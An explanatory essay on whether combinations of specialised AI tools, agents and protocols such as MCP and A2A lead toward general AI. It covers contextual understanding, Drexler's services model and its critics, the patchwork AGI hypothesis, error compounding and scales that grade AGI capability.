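# From specialised AI tools to general AI systems that understand context

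## What specialised tools, general systems and contextual understanding are

Most artificial intelligence has consisted of specialised tools, which are programs or models that do one kind of job. A chess engine, for example, cannot translate text or search for documents. A general system would perform well at most of the cognitive tasks that people do, including tasks its builders did not anticipate. A general system at human level is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the term has no agreed definition. Writers disagree about whether the standard should be a typical adult or a skilled professional, and about whether physical work counts, so a claim about AGI means little unless its author defines the term.

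Large language models have made the move from specialised tools to general systems a practical question. These models learn from very large collections of text, and a single one can write, translate, summarise and program. It can also operate specialised tools by sending them requests. A general system might therefore be unified, handling many kinds of task itself, or composite, with several tools, models or agents working on a task together. Researchers disagree about whether composite systems are a step toward general ones, what levels of capability a general system would have to reach, and when to expect one.

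### Contextual understanding

Contextual understanding means using what is particular to a situation. A competent person in a new job needs this as well as general ability, because much of the work depends on facts that hold only in that office, that week or for that client. Contextual understanding divides into three abilities, which one office task can illustrate.

Suppose an assistant prepares a firm's monthly travel expense claims, and this morning the finance department issued a new policy with unfamiliar categories and rates. The assistant first has to learn from the material it has just been given, by reading the policy and applying it to today's claims even where it contradicts common practice elsewhere. It should also keep what it has learned across sessions, so that next month it still knows the policy and any corrections the finance director made to the first batch without being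 told again. Finally, it should recognise what the situation calls for. If one of the claims belongs to the manager who normally approves them all, a good assistant sends it to somebody else, even though no instruction covers the case.

For a language model, the first ability depends on the context window, which is the text and other data the model can use at one time. Context learning means learning new knowledge from material in that window and applying it, without changing the model's weights (the numerical values set by training). Once the material leaves the window, the model no longer has it unless the weights are changed or the material is kept in outside memory, such as notes that other software saves and later puts back into the window. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its requests to tools and manages its memory.

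A system can have one of these abilities without the others. It might apply the new policy perfectly today and need the whole document again in a month. Another system might store every document the firm has produced and still send the manager's claim to the manager. The ability to recognise which fact is relevant is also hard to test, because a question that points to the fact makes it easier to recognise.

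### DARPA's three waves

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, put forward an influential version of the idea that context is the next stage of AI. In *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as the agency's director, Prabhakar sorted AI into three waves. In the first, called handcrafted knowledge, engineers wrote rules for a well-defined domain. The agency's usual example is tax preparation software. These programs could reason about narrow problems, but they could not learn and handled uncertainty poorly. The slides illustrate this with DARPA's race for driverless vehicles over 140 miles of dirt tracks. In 2004 the vehicles followed their satellite waypoints accurately but missed obstacles or detected ones that did not exist, and none finished. Five finished in 2005, and Prabhakar attributed the difference to a probabilistic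 algorithm that learned the terrain from sensor data.

That algorithm points to the second wave, statistical learning, in which engineers build a statistical model for a particular problem and train it on large amounts of data. Prabhakar said these systems could make fine-grained classifications and predictions, but had "no contextual capability" and little ability to reason. The third wave, contextual adaptation, was still to come. Its systems would build models that explain real-world phenomena, and would learn and reason as they encountered new tasks and situations.

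On 7 September 2018 DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a multi-year campaign to invest more than $2 billion in the third wave. The sum included existing programmes, so the new commitment was smaller. Steven Walker, DARPA's director at the time, described the aim as turning computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving". He argued that a machine without contextual reasoning must be trained for every eventuality, which is costly and ultimately impossible.

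Two of the programmes correspond closely to abilities in the expenses example. Highnam (2019), then DARPA's deputy director, described both in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*. Lifelong Learning Machines dealt with keeping what one has learned. Its aim was systems that learn while they work without "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old skills as new ones come in. Machine Common Sense dealt with recognising what a situation requires. Highnam's example was a machine advising people in a conflict zone, which would need a good idea of what each person already knew to judge when to speak and what to say. People under stress would soon switch off a machine that interrupted them to state the obvious.

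The three waves describe what a funding agency hoped to build, and they include no test of whether a system has reached a given wave. Language models also do not fit neatly into one wave. They are statistical learners, which places them in the second, but they can immediately use an unfamiliar document, an ability DARPA reserved for the third. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page now marks the programme as complete, but this records the end of its funding and does not settle whether machines can reason in context.

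### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces text and cannot look up today's temperature or change a record in a database by itself. To do either, it needs an application programming interface (API), a fixed format that one program uses to request something from another. A tool call is a request a model makes, through an API, for an outside program to do something and return the result. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, document the procedure in much the same way.

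OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* gives an example in which a developer describes a tool named get_weather to the model. The developer writes in plain English that the tool gets the current temperature in Celsius for a pair of coordinates, then lists the parameters, latitude and longitude, each with the type "number". The model receives this description in its context window together with the user's question, and has little other information about when the tool is useful.

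When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model produces a structured request instead of replying to the user. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input. Since the tool accepts only numbers, the model must convert "Paris" into a latitude and longitude. The tool in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* accepts a place name as text, so the model can skip that step.

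Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own, and that the developer's code or the provider's servers carry out the operation. The result is then added to the conversation. In OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the application sends the model the tool's definition, the original question, the model's own request and the tool's output together. The model can then write that it is 25°C in Paris, because the temperature is now in its context window.

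The weather service receives two numbers but not the reason for the request. The model has to decide whether to call the tool, what to put in the request and what the answer means for the user. Adding tools therefore lets a system do more without necessarily improving its understanding of the situation. The design of a tool's interface still affects performance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a model that made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, after it had moved out of its starting folder. The mistakes stopped when the developers changed the tool to require full paths. This is one company's anecdote, without figures, but it is a reason to check the tool's description before blaming a failure on the model.

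An agent is a model that repeats this cycle toward a goal. It reasons about the next step, calls a tool, takes in the result and continues until it finishes or reaches a limit. The term is used loosely, however, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. One study of "agents" may therefore have examined a program that calls a tool, and another a system that pursues an objective over many steps. One common measure of models working as agents is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

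### What the two protocols standardise

If every tool had its own format, developers would have to write a new connection for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by Anthropic, provides a common format for connecting AI applications to tools. An MCP server that offers tools mainly handles requests to list them, with the name, description and expected inputs of each, and requests to call one, which return a result or an error. The specification separates malformed requests, which a model can seldom fix, from failures such as a date in the wrong format, which should be reported to the model so it can correct the input and try again.

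The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so the protocol itself no longer links one call to the next. A shopping tool, for example, can still keep a basket, but it returns an identifier for the basket that the model has to pass back with every later call. The protocol's maintainers found that this works better than hidden session state, because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also makes the model partly responsible for the continuity of the task.

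The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. Ghumare (2026) reduces it to four objects in *A2A v1.0*. An Agent Card states what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A Task is a unit of work with a state, such as working, completed or waiting for input. The agents communicate through Messages, and an Artifact is what the task produces. The protocol treats the agent doing the work as opaque, so the delegating agent can't access its tools, memory, model or plan.

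Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate the division between MCP and A2A with a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's agent reads its own inventory system through MCP. It then uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent for the ingredient, and the supplier's agent may offer a substitute and continue the exchange over several turns. Neither agent can see into the other's systems, which suits firms that do not want to expose them but limits the context the agents share. If the restaurant's agent fails to mention a customer's allergy, the supplier's agent has no way to look it up. Both protocols are now widely used, and both standardise the form of an exchange while leaving its content to the models at either end.

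### Four ways to arrange the parts

Anthropic distinguishes workflows, which follow a path set in advance by code, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. There are four arrangements if we also count systems with several agents and systems without tools.

| Arrangement | What determines the next step | The expense claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline of specialised tools | Code written in advance | One program reads the receipts, the next converts currencies, the next checks the rates, always in that order |
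| General model that calls specialised tools | The model, after each result | The model reads the policy, looks up an exchange rate or a calendar when it needs one, and drafts the report |
| Several agents under an orchestrator | The orchestrator, a program or model that assigns the parts | One agent checks receipts and another the policy, and the orchestrator combines their findings |
| Model working alone | The model, with no outside help | Someone pastes in the policy and the claims, and the model answers from those |

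A pipeline can contain language models and still follow a fixed path, as when one call drafts an outline and the next writes the document from it. A model acting as orchestrator instead divides the task when it arrives, which suits tasks whose parts cannot be predicted. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, use "AI agents" only for single systems that use tools and "agentic AI" for groups of specialised agents that share the work, but Lassiter and Bent note that many writers do not distinguish between the two terms.

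Adding components does not always improve an AI system. Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design, and reports that for many applications a single model call is usually enough if its context window includes relevant documents and examples. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound from step to step. The advice draws on useful experience with dozens of teams, but not on a controlled comparison.

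"Coordinating tools" can mean any of the first three arrangements, and evidence about one may not apply to another. If a pipeline processes claims flawlessly, that shows its developers anticipated those claims, but it is little evidence of how a model would choose tools for an unfamiliar job. When a general model does well with tools, the model itself may account for much of the success. A team of agents may fail because information gets lost between them, which would not happen to a single model with the same tools.

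### What "stepping stone" can mean

The claim that joined tools are a stepping stone to general systems can mean three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

On the strongest reading, a system made of many specialised tools is itself general. Enough well-coordinated tools would cover most cognitive tasks, and nobody would need to build a unified system. K. Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services is the best-known version of this idea. Evidence for this reading would have to include success on tasks for which nobody had prepared a tool or procedure, since specialised tools can already cover a long list of foreseen tasks.

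The phrase can also describe a sequence in which composite systems come first and a unified system later replaces them. This concerns only the order, so it could be true even if the earlier systems contributed nothing to the later one.

The last meaning is causal. Composite systems help developers build a unified one by supplying data, such as records of successful tool calls for training, interfaces that the later system can use from its first day, or income to pay for the research. Joined tools could be a stepping stone in this sense without ever becoming general themselves. To support this claim, one would have to show that the data, interfaces or income contributed to the later system, and a high score for the composite system would not show that.

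## Theoretical arguments for and against joined tools as a route to general intelligence

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), published just before large language models came into wide use, gave the fullest defence of the idea that enough well-coordinated tools would amount to a general system. Drexler called his model Comprehensive AI Services, where a service is a system that does a bounded task with bounded resources. His standard example is translation, which takes in text, produces text and then ends. A translator may need wide knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology to find the right words, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

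### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler's argument runs roughly like this:

1. For any cognitive task that people do, a service or a combination of services could come to do it.
2. Developing a new service is also work of this kind. It consists of interpreting a request, proposing a design, building and testing the system, and upgrading it after use.
3. A collection of services can therefore include the service of developing new ones, and can extend itself when it meets a task it does not cover.
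4. General intelligence is the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of abilities.
5. The collection as a whole is therefore generally intelligent, even if none of its parts is.

To explain how a collection of services could extend itself, Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and services as tiles that each cover a region. Software can build this map from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts, images or products so that similar items get similar numbers. The system finds the right service for a task by looking for the nearest tile. This was already practical in 2019, when one search method he cites could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds. If a task falls into a gap between tiles, a slower service that uses more resources trains a specialist to fill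 it. An even slower layer of automated research backs up that service.

Drexler also expected many specialist systems instead of one large one. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little to do with one another from day to day, so a company gains little by merging them, and he thought similar reasoning would apply to machines. He expected diminishing returns from extending one system to cover all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean.

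Drexler's conclusion follows from his premises, but the premises already contain much of it. He assumes that AI can come to automate every human task, which includes AI research. He acknowledges that definitions matter here, since "comprehensive" in the model's name means much the same as "general" in AGI. On his account, anyone who thinks an AGI could do more than a full set of services has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. Feasibility is the main question, because the model shifts the difficulty of being general onto the services that develop and coordinate the others. If either job requires a broad understanding of the world, the collection contains a general system.

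The manager's own expense claim is a small example of this. Every service could work correctly and the claim would still go to that same manager for approval, unless a developer had foreseen the case or the coordinating service detected the problem without being prompted.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, accepted much of it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he was sympathetic to the prediction that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that services could keep competing with a unified system once developers knew how to build one.

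One of Ngo's reasons was that many complex tasks do not split into separate parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed through conversations and reading. This impression drew on much else that he knew, and it kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service could do the understanding and pass the result to another that did the writing.

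This is a single example from introspection, and people do write reports in teams, partly because they read one another's drafts, attend the same meetings and share much of the same background. An engineer could similarly give every agent in a group the full record of the work. But each agent would then have to understand all of it, and an agent that can do that is no longer very specialised. Drexler would answer that much knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks, which seems right for running a chemical plant but less so for writing an essay. How much a system loses by dividing the work therefore depends on the task.

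Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do. If many services need the same faculties, building them once, in one system, would probably be more efficient. And if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, nobody would need to train another specialised system for each task the existing ones don't cover.

Finally, he thought the overseer, the part of the system that combines the others, would need a broad understanding of the world to use existing modules well on an unfamiliar task. He guessed that Drexler would say the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. If so, they disagreed about how well a divided overseer could compete with a unified one, and neither had evidence on that in 2019.

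Ngo objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least be able to understand, what each module does and how it connects to the rest. Even on the fairly simple tasks of the time, systems trained as a whole were doing better than systems assembled from parts people had designed. He did not object to modules as such, since a general system might well have specialised parts, as the brain does.

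### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made a more general version of this point in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods based on search and learning overtook the hand-built programs by using more computation. Sutton concluded that, as computation gets cheaper, general methods that scale with it work best in the long run.

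Sutton's argument extends easily to tool calls, though he was not writing about them. When developers decide that one program reads the receipts and another checks the rates, they build their own understanding of the job into the system. If the pattern Sutton described holds, a general model trained with enough computation will eventually do the whole job better.

The first of two good replies is that the argument is a generalisation from past cases and includes no timetable. A hand-built system may stay ahead for years, and a firm that has to process claims this month has no reason to wait.

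The other reply is that a system can learn its division of labour. Drexler cites a translation model that contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that chose several of them for each sentence fragment. The experts' specialities emerged during training without being assigned, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. Similarly, a general model can learn when to use a calculator or a search engine. Sutton's argument therefore counts heavily against fixed pipelines of specialised tools, but hardly against a general model that calls tools.

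### A general model came first

Drexler published his report in January 2019, and OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month later. Over the next few years, its successors learned to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions within one system, and developers then connected them to search engines, databases and other programs. Specialised tools had existed for decades, but no one had joined them into anything like a general system. Developers instead built the general model first and added tools to it, roughly the reverse of what Drexler had expected.

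After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but now observed that one general technology could provide many of them, because general models are easy to adapt to particular roles. He had also argued that packing every ability into one agent would only hide the complexity of the job. He conceded that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought.

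He still supported the model. He noted that developers were, in practice, combining language models with tools and other models, and he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of task-focused ones.

The revised position is easier to defend, partly because it predicts less. It is about how people organise AI systems, so it can hold whether specialised systems or a general model came first. The original report made the riskier prediction that superhuman services would come before advanced general agents. The arrival of broad models that were far from superhuman at most tasks did not settle that prediction, but Drexler's doubt that a single system could cover such a wide range of tasks now looks mistaken.

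### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

A newer version of the argument starts with agents built on language models. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and they define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people routinely perform.

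One argument for joined tools starts from the uneven abilities of individual agents, which can reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Agents also differ in the tools they can use and in the software around them, which often improves an agent's performance in one field but somewhat worsens it in others. If agents can find one another and delegate work, each task can go to the agent best equipped for it. A large and varied enough network might then cover everything people routinely do, even if nobody had set out to build a general system.

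Their example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C specialises in reading documents and extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the market news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. On this account, the group can do financial analysis, which no single member can do alone.

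The example is weaker than it looks because B, C and D differ mainly in what they have access to. A single general model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could follow the same steps. The hard parts are dividing the job sensibly and interpreting the results together, and agent A does both. Context can also be lost when one agent passes results to another. If a footnote in one filing explains that the company changed its accounting year, but C passes on only the revenue figures, D will find a trend that does not exist, and nothing in particular would alert A to the error.

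Evidence from the same company also casts doubt on how different the agents really are. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers large groups of agents as one possible route from AGI to superintelligence. It observes that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial, because the "specialists" are frequently one general model with different instructions. When such groups do better, it is often because the agents work in parallel. The paper leaves open whether this will change, and whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more than its members could separately. Its collective route also starts from agents that are already AGIs, so it doesn't support the idea that less capable agents could together form an AGI.

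Tomašev and colleagues also make an economic argument. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. The market would then fill with specialists, and progress would come from better ways to direct work among them. The density of the network would depend on how easy it is to connect and deploy agents, so they regard common protocols such as MCP and A2A as critical.

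This is a good reason to expect specialists to be widely used, but a weaker reason to expect a network of them to be general. Developers build specialists for tasks that come up often enough to pay for the work. Generality matters most for rare and unforeseen tasks, where there is little demand to support a specialist. A well-designed orchestrator would send those tasks to an expensive general model, so the network's generality would come from that model.

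The hypothesis also allows for a sudden change. Skills might accumulate gradually across the network, but they might also go unused until somebody introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing tasks and choosing tools. General ability could then appear without anyone training a more capable specialist. Under the hypothesis, this could happen even without an orchestrator, if agents found one another's skills and borrowed or bought them directly. A network that hires people for narrow or physical jobs would also count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided that the agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

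Since there might be no clear moment when general intelligence arrives, Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs to watch for. The main one is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of cognitive work. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability, and changes in which agents communicate with each other, especially the formation of stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

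These signs would be useful, but the main one needs a careful baseline. If the network has search, code execution and a hundred times the computing power of a single agent without those tools, the comparison mostly measures resources. A fairer test would give the single agent the same tools and computing power. The paper also does not specify how broad the range of tasks would have to be.

### Does general intelligence need unifying ideas?

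Some researchers would deny that a collection of specialists was intelligent even if it covered most cognitive tasks. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) replies to one such view, from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025). As Kilov presents it, they distinguish between gaining abilities and being intelligent. A language model's accuracy at three-digit addition may jump from 1% to 80% as the model grows from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters, but they would count this only as a new ability. For them, intelligence means solving many kinds of problem with a few compact ideas, and carrying an idea from one field to another by analogy. Their example is the inverse square law, which describes gravity, electrostatics and sound. By this standard, "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" make no progress toward intelligence.

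Kilov answers that most people would fail this standard too. He argues that human experts are intelligent even though their expertise consists mainly of many narrow patterns that transfer poorly, so the same kind of expertise should count as intelligence in machines. A system with millions of specialised modules, which he calls an archipelago of experts, would therefore be generally intelligent even if no common principle united it.

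Much of his evidence comes from experiments on people. In a 1980 study by Gick and Holyoak, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the surrounding tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads, but in one version only 3 of 15 such participants found the solution. When the researchers told participants to use the story as a hint, all of them solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another.

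Experts have similar trouble when conditions change. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. The more expert bridge players were, the harder they found it to adapt to arbitrary rule changes, and experienced accountants struggled more than novices to apply a tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov accepts that people sometimes transfer ideas between fields, but he thinks most apparent flexibility comes from having met so many cases that few are really new.

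The evidence supports a modest view of human expertise better than it supports the archipelago. An accountant confused by a new tax law can study it, ask a colleague and get it right next year, and could also learn to cook or to manage a team. A fixed set of modules is as narrow as the accountant's existing habits, but it cannot add new skills unless it also contains something that builds modules, as Drexler's model does. The tumour experiment also supports the modest view. People who failed to notice the analogy could usually apply it after a hint, so they lacked the ability to see unprompted that something they already knew was relevant.

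Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "intelligence", which no experiment will settle. The practical question is how often ordinary work presents situations that no stored pattern covers. If such situations are rare, a large archipelago could do most jobs without any deep principles, but if they are common, the ability to do a lot with a few ideas has practical value. Kilov also describes current language models as vast assemblages of specialised patterns, so an archipelago could exist inside a single model. His argument is about whether intelligence needs unifying principles, and is no particular reason to prefer separate tools joined through APIs.

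### The missing coordination layer

Another proposal keeps the general model but changes how it is controlled. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that language models already hold most of the patterns that reasoning needs, yet often fail even when they have the necessary knowledge. Chang concludes that what they lack is a layer above the model that directs and checks its work, and that building one is the way to AGI.

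The layer has four levels. The lowest connects the task to the right patterns in the model, the next checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, the third keeps a record of decisions and can undo them, and the highest coordinates several agents and decides when to answer, revise or refuse. For the lowest level, Chang gives a score, S = ρ − d − γ log k, where ρ is how strongly the examples in the context evoke a pattern, d is how unstable the result is under small changes, k is the number of examples and γ sets how much a larger k lowers S. The model follows whichever rule scores higher, the one in the examples or the one it learned in training. In one demonstration, two examples that used the minus sign for addition made every leading model tested answer 11 to "8 − 3". Chang calls the framework descriptive, so it cannot yet predict how a model will behave.

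The main evidence for checking comes from a test on 100 mathematics problems with false hints. GPT-3.5 never adopted the hint, while GPT-4o did so 4.2% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 11.4% of the time. GPT-5.1's rate fell to zero when a separate judge compared the reasoning with the answer and triggered another attempt if they conflicted. With the judge, however, the system also rejected 12% of valid hints.

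This is a small test by the designer of the method. The figures are also unclear, because Chang gives 11.4% both as GPT-5.1's overall failure rate and as the share of failures in which the model had worked out the correct answer before adopting the hint. If the second is right, the knowledge was visibly present in only about one failure in nine, which is weak support for the claim that control is the main thing missing.

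On a set of causal reasoning problems, leading models scored at least 96% on a measure called Safety when the questions concerned observed patterns, but between 20% and 75% when the questions concerned what would have happened under different conditions. Chang makes the testable prediction that neither larger models nor more training in reasoning will bring the two scores within 10 points of each other without an external layer. He accepts that coordination cannot supply knowledge a model never learned, replace physical experience or help when there is no time to deliberate.

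Even if the prediction holds, it would support a particular kind of composite. Chang's layer controls general models, and could do so without any specialised tools. Confirming the prediction would be evidence that a general model needs memory and checks around it, but would not show that specialised tools can be combined into a general system.

### How errors compound

Chang also answers a common objection to agents, that small errors build up over a long task until it fails. He regards this as a failure of control that checks and retries can fix. The figures below, which are calculated rather than measured, give a rough idea of how much checks and retries could help.

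Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a check after each step catches 80% of errors and allows one retry, which also has a 95% chance of being right, a step succeeds when it is right the first time (0.95) or when the check catches an error and the retry works (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.038). The chance of success rises to 98.8% for each step and about 79% for the whole task.

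| Assumptions | Each step | All 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 36% |
| Check catches 80% of errors, one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| Same check, but it also sends back 10% of correct work | 98.3% | 71% |
| Check catches 80% of errors, but a retry works only half the time | 97% | 54% |

Errors compound in the same way whether one model works through 20 steps or 20 agents do one step each, so compounding is not an objection to joined tools in particular. However, dividing the work adds handovers, each of which is another place for an error to enter. Even with checks, at a success rate of 98.8% per step, a task of 100 steps would succeed only about 30% of the time.

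All of these figures assume that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Real errors may well cluster. If 5% of tasks went wrong at every step and the rest had no errors, each step would still be right 95% of the time, but 95% of whole tasks would succeed instead of 36%. Researchers therefore have to measure how errors spread through a real system.

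The assumption is most likely to be too optimistic about retries. An agent that has misread the new expense policy will probably misread it again, and a checker built on the same model may make the same mistake. A separate program that recalculates the totals would not share the mistake, but it can only catch the kinds of error its developers thought to look for.

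## Scales that define levels of capability

Some researchers have tried to set a standard for how general a system has to be, which neither DARPA's three waves nor the patchwork AGI hypothesis does. Their scales differ in what they measure, which people they compare systems with, and whether they judge a model alone or with its tools. The same system can therefore look close to AGI on one scale and far from it on another.

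### Levels of AGI

Several later scales build on Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the levels of performance:

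- Level 0: no AI
- Level 1, Emerging: comparable to an unskilled person
- Level 2, Competent: at the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, Expert: at the 90th percentile
- Level 4, Virtuoso: at the 99th percentile
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human

A narrow system is assigned a level based on one kind of task, whereas a general system must perform at that level across most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as a Virtuoso narrow system, while the leading language models of about 2024 reached only Emerging AGI because their broad abilities were inconsistent.

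Autonomy is a separate axis from performance. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that it grades how people and the system work together, and that a system does not need more autonomy to reach a higher level of performance. An Expert system could still wait for a person's approval at every step, and a careless firm could let an Emerging system pay expense claims unsupervised.

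Morris and colleagues described what a good set of benchmarks would need to do but did not provide one, so anyone who assigns a level has to choose the tasks. The levels depend on results, so they allow for a composite system. But the requirement to learn new skills would exclude a fixed set of tools, which has the same weakness as Kilov's archipelago of experts. That requirement is also the closest the scale comes to contextual understanding.

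### Degrees of generality

Levels of AGI sorts systems into only two categories of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide generality into six degrees. A system at G.0 can do nothing in any domain, and one at G.1 has mastered a single task. G.2 covers a group of closely related tasks, such as board games, and G.3 covers several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic. A system at G.4 can work in most human cognitive domains, and one at G.5 can work in all of them.

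They also grade autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy. Goal complexity is how well a system can break a goal into parts and balance them. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Their ratings of four systems, each out of 5, are:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
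| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. This fits the view that tools let a system do more without making it more general, but it is weak evidence. The two models differ in much besides their tools, and the ratings are based on two researchers' judgement rather than on tests. G.3 is also so wide that a system could master many new domains and still be rated G.3. A system must master a majority of cognitive domains to reach G.4, so the boundary depends on how one divides cognitive work into domains.

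Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework treats contextual understanding as part of goal complexity. At the highest degree of goal complexity, an agent can interpret objectives that nobody has fully specified. For example, the instruction "Process this month's claims" leaves open how to handle a claim that belongs to the manager who approves them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not propose a test for this ability.

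### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind returned to the problem of measurement in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from ten mental faculties that psychology and neuroscience suggest are important for intelligent behaviour. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others.

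Their procedure has three steps:

1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. Researchers work out what share of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and report the ten results as a profile, with no total.

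The comparison is with ordinary adults, whereas Levels of AGI uses skilled adults. Even so, a system above the median on all ten faculties would have a profile that is unusual among people. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so the real share would be higher, though probably still well below half.

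This scale covers contextual understanding more fully than the others. Learning includes taking in the new expense policy, and memory includes still knowing it next month. Memory also includes remembering to act when a cue appears, such as buying milk when passing a shop. Noticing the problem with the manager's claim would draw on attention and social cognition. However, Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, which are much of what contextual understanding needs. They show profiles only for hypothetical systems.

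Burnell and colleagues would judge a composite system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work, the parts may be hard to separate, and testing the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. But a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A test of historical knowledge also no longer tests memory if the system can search the internet. They say that, at a minimum, the people the system is compared with should have the same tools.

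### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives models a score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results by finding which scores rise and fall together. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to an AGI Score, and a system that scores 100 meets the paper's definition of AGI.

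| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

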